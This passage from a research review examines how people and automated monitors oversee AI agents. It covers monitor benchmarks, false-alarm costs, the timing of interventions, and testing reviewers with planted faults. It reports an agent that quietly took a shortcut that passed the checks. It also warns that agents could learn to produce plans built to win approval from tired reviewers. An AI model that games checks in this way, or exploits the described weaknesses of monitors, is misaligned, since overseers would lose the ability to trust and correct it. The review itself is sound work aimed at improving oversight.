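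The developers relied on four shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. They treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had known for about a month. An agent's plan often doesn't match its actions closely enough to serve as a record of them.

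Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers skipped live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so these habits may have changed. But the interviewees were experienced people at well-resourced companies, and there is little reason to expect users with less time and knowledge to supervise agents more closely.

Reviewing only the finished work can miss serious errors. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a computational biology team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the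 permitted error. The team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps.

Checking every step is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

### What people do with concepts they can edit

A short list of concepts could be easier to review than thousands of words. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with concept bottlenecks.

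In the first study, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs, with a model's diagnosis as a second opinion. The model displayed concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider, and moving a slider updated the model's diagnosis. In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Some players saw only the recommendation, some also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards, and some could edit those concepts. Half of the players used a model that was deliberately less accurate.

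With the accurate model, blackjack players who saw the concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the recommendation. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was only just statistically significant.

Editing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. Among the blackjack players, it mainly increased agreement with the model. In games with edits, players' moves matched the model's original recommendation 77% of the time and its final one 83% of the time. Furby and colleagues warn that this agreement can become misplaced trust.

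The dermatology experts showed the opposite pattern. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they edited a concept and in 82% of the cases where they didn't. The model diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly, so Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped the experts trust it to the right degree. Another explanation is that the experts edited concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

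People used the sliders for more than correcting mistakes. Furby and colleagues classify 160 of the players' 243 edits as adjustments, such as moving a slider partway or changing the same concept repeatedly to see what happened. Only 14 of the experts' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. This suggests that concept edits can be useful for testing a model even when they don't correct it. For example, the storage agent's overseer could raise the value for "backup" in a paused copy of the agent and see, without risking any data, whether it still chose to delete the folder.

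### Whether people can keep watching

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practices and the less prepared she is when it fails. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless commands stops looking closely at them, and a developer who no longer writes code gradually loses the skill to judge it.

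They also warn that if developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it, the agent may learn to produce plans that tired people will approve. Rewarding a readout for looking harmless carries a similar danger.

The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is limited. Some of the evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and the evidence on agents is mostly interviews and personal accounts. The three works by Dhanorkar, Mitchell and their colleagues and by Passi and Singh share a co-author, Samir Passi, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A stronger test would follow the same overseers for months and measure how many errors they catch.

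One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must decide whether to authorise one action in a plan already under way. To judge that action, she must remember what the agent has done and anticipate what it will do next.

A more practical reply is that AI helpers can read everything and pass on only the cases that need a person. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend automating any check that doesn't require judgement and having people review related actions in batches. But they argue that better tools can't make up for a tired or badly placed reviewer. They would also give overseers breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and choose people who don't benefit from approving the agent's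 output.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 steps a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful steps and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the 1,009 alarms take about 34 hours, which is more work than four people can do in an eight-hour day. Only one alarm in 112 is real, so a reviewer could work for more than three hours between real ones, and people start approving everything under these conditions.

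Now suppose an AI helper reads the alarms first. It passes on 90% of the real ones and clears 95% of the false ones.

| | Harmful steps that reach a person | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 of 10 | About 1,000 | 34 hours |
| Monitor and AI helper | About 8 of 10 | About 50 | 2 hours |

The helper makes the work manageable for one person, but roughly one more harm a day gets missed. That could still be an improvement, because an exhausted reviewer would probably miss more than one of the nine. But the helper would have to do this well on cases that have already fooled the monitor. If both respond to the same misleading words, the helper will clear far fewer false alarms. The company should therefore also have someone read a random sample of the alarms the helper discards. Reading thirty a day would take an hour.

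To keep the review time to an hour without a helper, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. Few of the monitors compared earlier came close to that.

### Predicting a failure and preventing it

A monitor that predicts failures accurately can still make an agent less successful, because intervening doesn't always prevent a failure and can derail a run that would have succeeded. This is called the intervention paradox. Suppose 20 of 100 runs would fail without intervention. The monitor detects 18 of them, and its intervention rescues 6. It also interrupts 16 of the 80 good runs and derails 8. The number of successful runs falls from 80 to 78, even though the monitor detected 90% of the failures.

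In general, with each quantity expressed as a share:

change in success = (failing runs × detected × rescued) − (good runs × interrupted × derailed)

A developer who measures only detection and false alarms knows two of the three factors in each product. The missing factors are the shares rescued and derailed, which depend on how the agent responds.

In replay experiments by Canale and Soulis, supervisors were much better at detecting failing runs than at rescuing them. Each of the five live supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in 1 to 8 of the 25 successful ones. Yet their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points.

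GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs but had the smallest effect. It did better when repairing runs after the fact. The rules of the live test don't seem to explain the difference, since 90% of its after-the-fact repairs were at steps where a live supervisor could also have acted, and the comparison leaves out the penalty for interrupting. The more likely reasons are when and how it intervened. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it picked when it knew the run had failed. In 81%, its intervention made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Canale and Soulis point out that such an early prompt leaves the later decision to the agent, which can then repeat its mistake.

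Interrupting successful runs did almost no damage in this experiment, but Canale and Soulis included only those that still succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted, so these runs were unusually robust. In the LivePlan study, by contrast, programming agents that received frequent advice failed some tasks that they had solved without help.

### Finding the right moment to interrupt

If a monitor can intervene too early as well as too late, it has to learn when to act. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to decide before each action whether to let the agent continue, pause to ask a question, or stop the agent.

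For their training data, a language model marked three points in each unsafe run. These are the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. The reward for each response depends on where the agent is:

| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Visible risk, no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
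| Violation, with later chances to prevent harm | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the violation, before the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the storage example, the risk becomes visible when the agent selects a folder called "nightly-archive" for deletion. The best response at that point is to ask whether another copy exists. Once the agent issues a permanent delete command, asking earns the same penalty as doing nothing, and only stopping earns a reward.

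Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of StepSafe on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. They counted a harm as missed if the monitor did not intervene by the last chance to prevent it.

| Monitor | Harms missed | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a prompt | 22.2% | 11.5% |
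| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

ShieldAgent, an earlier open monitor, misses few harms because it interrupts most safe runs. StepSafe is more balanced, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed fewer harms and interrupted fewer safe runs than either version of StepSafe. StepSafe's advantage is that it is a small open model that a company can run itself. It would still interrupt at least 200 of every 1,000 safe runs, which is too many for people to handle but could be acceptable for a first filter.

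The timing was better than these totals suggest. In 59% of unsafe runs, the smaller version first intervened at the last chance or one action before it, and in about 20% it intervened earlier.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether the monitor was responding to the violation or just to a sensitive subject. They paired 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task. StepSafe judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs and interrupted both in 16.5%. The untrained model it started from interrupted both in 55%. Part of the improvement came from rules the monitor wrote during training to explain why the risky-looking actions behind its false alarms were allowed.

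These results measure whether alarms were timely, not whether they prevented harm. The runs were recordings, so nobody answered the monitor's questions and no agent continued after an interruption. Replaying the runs from the point of intervention, as Canale and Soulis do, would show how many agents then completed the task safely.

### Matching the response to the risk

How sure an overseer needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. If a pause costs *C*, the harm would cost *H*, and the probability of harm is *p*, pausing is worthwhile when:

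*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

If a pause takes $5 of someone's time and losing the backups would cost $50,000, the overseer should pause the agent whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.01%. If the company keeps deleted folders for 30 days and restoring one costs $100, the threshold rises to 5%. The calculation assumes that the pause leads to the right decision and that the estimated chance of harm is a real probability, which a probe's score often isn't.

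A threshold of 0.01% would send almost every deletion to a person, and reviewers would again get too many alarms. Making deletions recoverable is therefore often better than improving the monitor, because it reduces both the harm and the number of interruptions. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a customer, and the company should focus its reviewers' time on those.

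The overseer's options range from a brief pause to retraining the model. They differ in how much she has to understand before using them.

| Response | When it fits | What she needs to know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and ask | An irreversible action and an unclear warning | Something may be wrong | Delay, and a possibly misleading answer |
| Block the action | A clear breach of a rule | This action is wrong | The agent may try another route |
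| Correct the plan or premise in words | A mistake the agent can fix | What the agent misunderstood | The agent may not follow the correction |
| Edit a concept | A model whose responses to such edits developers have tested | Which concept is wrong | The edit may do nothing or cause a new error |
| Steer the activations | A known failure that developers have replayed | Which direction and strength work | Side effects that don't appear in the transcript |
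| Roll back | Damage that software can undo | When the trouble began | Sent emails and payments remain |
| Retrain | The same failure in many runs | What causes it | Slow, and may hide the signs of the problem |

Pausing suits an overseer who is unsure, because she can still let the agent continue. Stopping for good, as in Precrime Intervention, requires more confidence because a false alarm leaves the whole task unfinished. Concept editing and steering require the most knowledge and have the weakest record of correcting agents, so they are better suited to failures that developers have already studied than to unexpected ones during a run.

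Rollback works best with a correction. If the software restores the storage account but leaves the agent's premise unchanged, the agent may delete the same folder again. The developer who restarted runs with a better prompt was doing a simple version of both. Restarting also removes the misunderstanding from the agent's context, which may be why it worked better than arguing with the agent.

### What to show the overseer

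To choose among these responses, the overseer needs information she can judge quickly. Passi and Singh recommend showing the few cues that reveal a consequential failure while there is still time to act, instead of everything the software can log.

The best example comes from the same biology laboratory. An agent had to classify whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher, called Ryo in the paper, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate, and if they don't, something has gone wrong in the earlier processing. He could check this at a glance because he knew how flies walk.

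The same plot can also fail to show errors. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1. An agent that confuses the two attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the lines still alternate as they should. An overseer needs cues for the mistakes that would matter most, though each cue covers only some of them.

Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. That preference doesn't show how many concepts a person can check accurately, and 32 would be far too many to check at every step of a long run. For the deletion in the storage example, three concepts would cover most of what the overseer has to decide: whether this is the only copy, whether anyone can undo the deletion, and whether someone authorised it. Each should link to evidence outside the model, such as the backup log, so she can check it.

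Disagreements between signals also deserve a prominent place, such as "backup" appearing in a readout when the agent's written reasoning never mentions it.

The right amount of detail depends on the reader. Passi and Singh suggest that an expert doing high-stakes work may need the full record of actions and tool calls, while a beginner may need alerts and a simple summary. They also propose letting users click on part of the output to see the steps behind it. The agent should not be the only source of that explanation. A company also can't judge a display by whether people like it, since the interface Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made users more confident but not much more accurate.

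### Testing the loop with planted faults

The most direct way to find out whether oversight works is to plant known faults and count how many of them reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these faults canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or get more training.

A full test should cover every stage from alarm to recovery. Suppose that the monitor flags 90% of planted faults, the reviewer recognises 80% of those, and her correction leads the agent to finish safely in 60% of the cases she recognises:

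0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.43

The company would then handle only 43% of the faults successfully, although its monitor detects 90%. The separate figures also show that improving the corrections would help more than improving the monitor. Detecting every fault would raise the 43% to 48%, while making 90% of corrections succeed would raise it to 65%.

Small tests leave considerable doubt. Even if a reviewer catches all 20 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident only that she would catch at least 86% of such faults.

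Planted faults should resemble real ones and appear among ordinary work. For the storage agent, testers could create one folder that holds the only copy of some dummy data and another that looks the same but has a verified copy elsewhere, then have the agent propose deleting both. A reviewer who blocks both deletions has learned to distrust the word "backup", and one who approves both isn't checking. The software must hold or simulate the planted actions so that a missed fault does no damage.

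Planting faults can also change how well reviewers perform. Adding 20 a day to a queue with 9 real ones more than triples the share of alarms that point to a fault, which may keep reviewers more alert. This helps if the company keeps planting faults, but a short trial would overstate how well reviewers perform without them. Mitchell and colleagues caution that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to rank staff, reviewers may learn to spot the tests rather than the real problems.

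### What the EU AI Act and an international agreement ask for

Some of these choices will soon be legal duties in the European Union. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and intervene in, override or reverse the system's actions. Dhanorkar and colleagues add that overseers need to understand the system's limitations.

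These duties set out what a person must be able to do, but not how. A company could try to meet them with action logs and a stop button, with readable concepts, or with both. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision. The shortcuts that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues partly support that objection. Planting faults would be one way for a company to answer it.

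The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The storage agent would probably not count as high-risk, so adopting these safeguards would be its owner's choice.

Researchers, AI developers and government institutes also agreed on non-binding safety priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They called for research on monitoring agents in real time and intervening while they run. Their principles for managing agents include limited permissions, auditable records, reliable ways to interrupt an agent, behaviour that people can understand, and human oversight. They also called for ways to verify the AI systems that supervise other AI systems, because developers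 increasingly delegate supervision to AI and may struggle to understand how their own oversight works.
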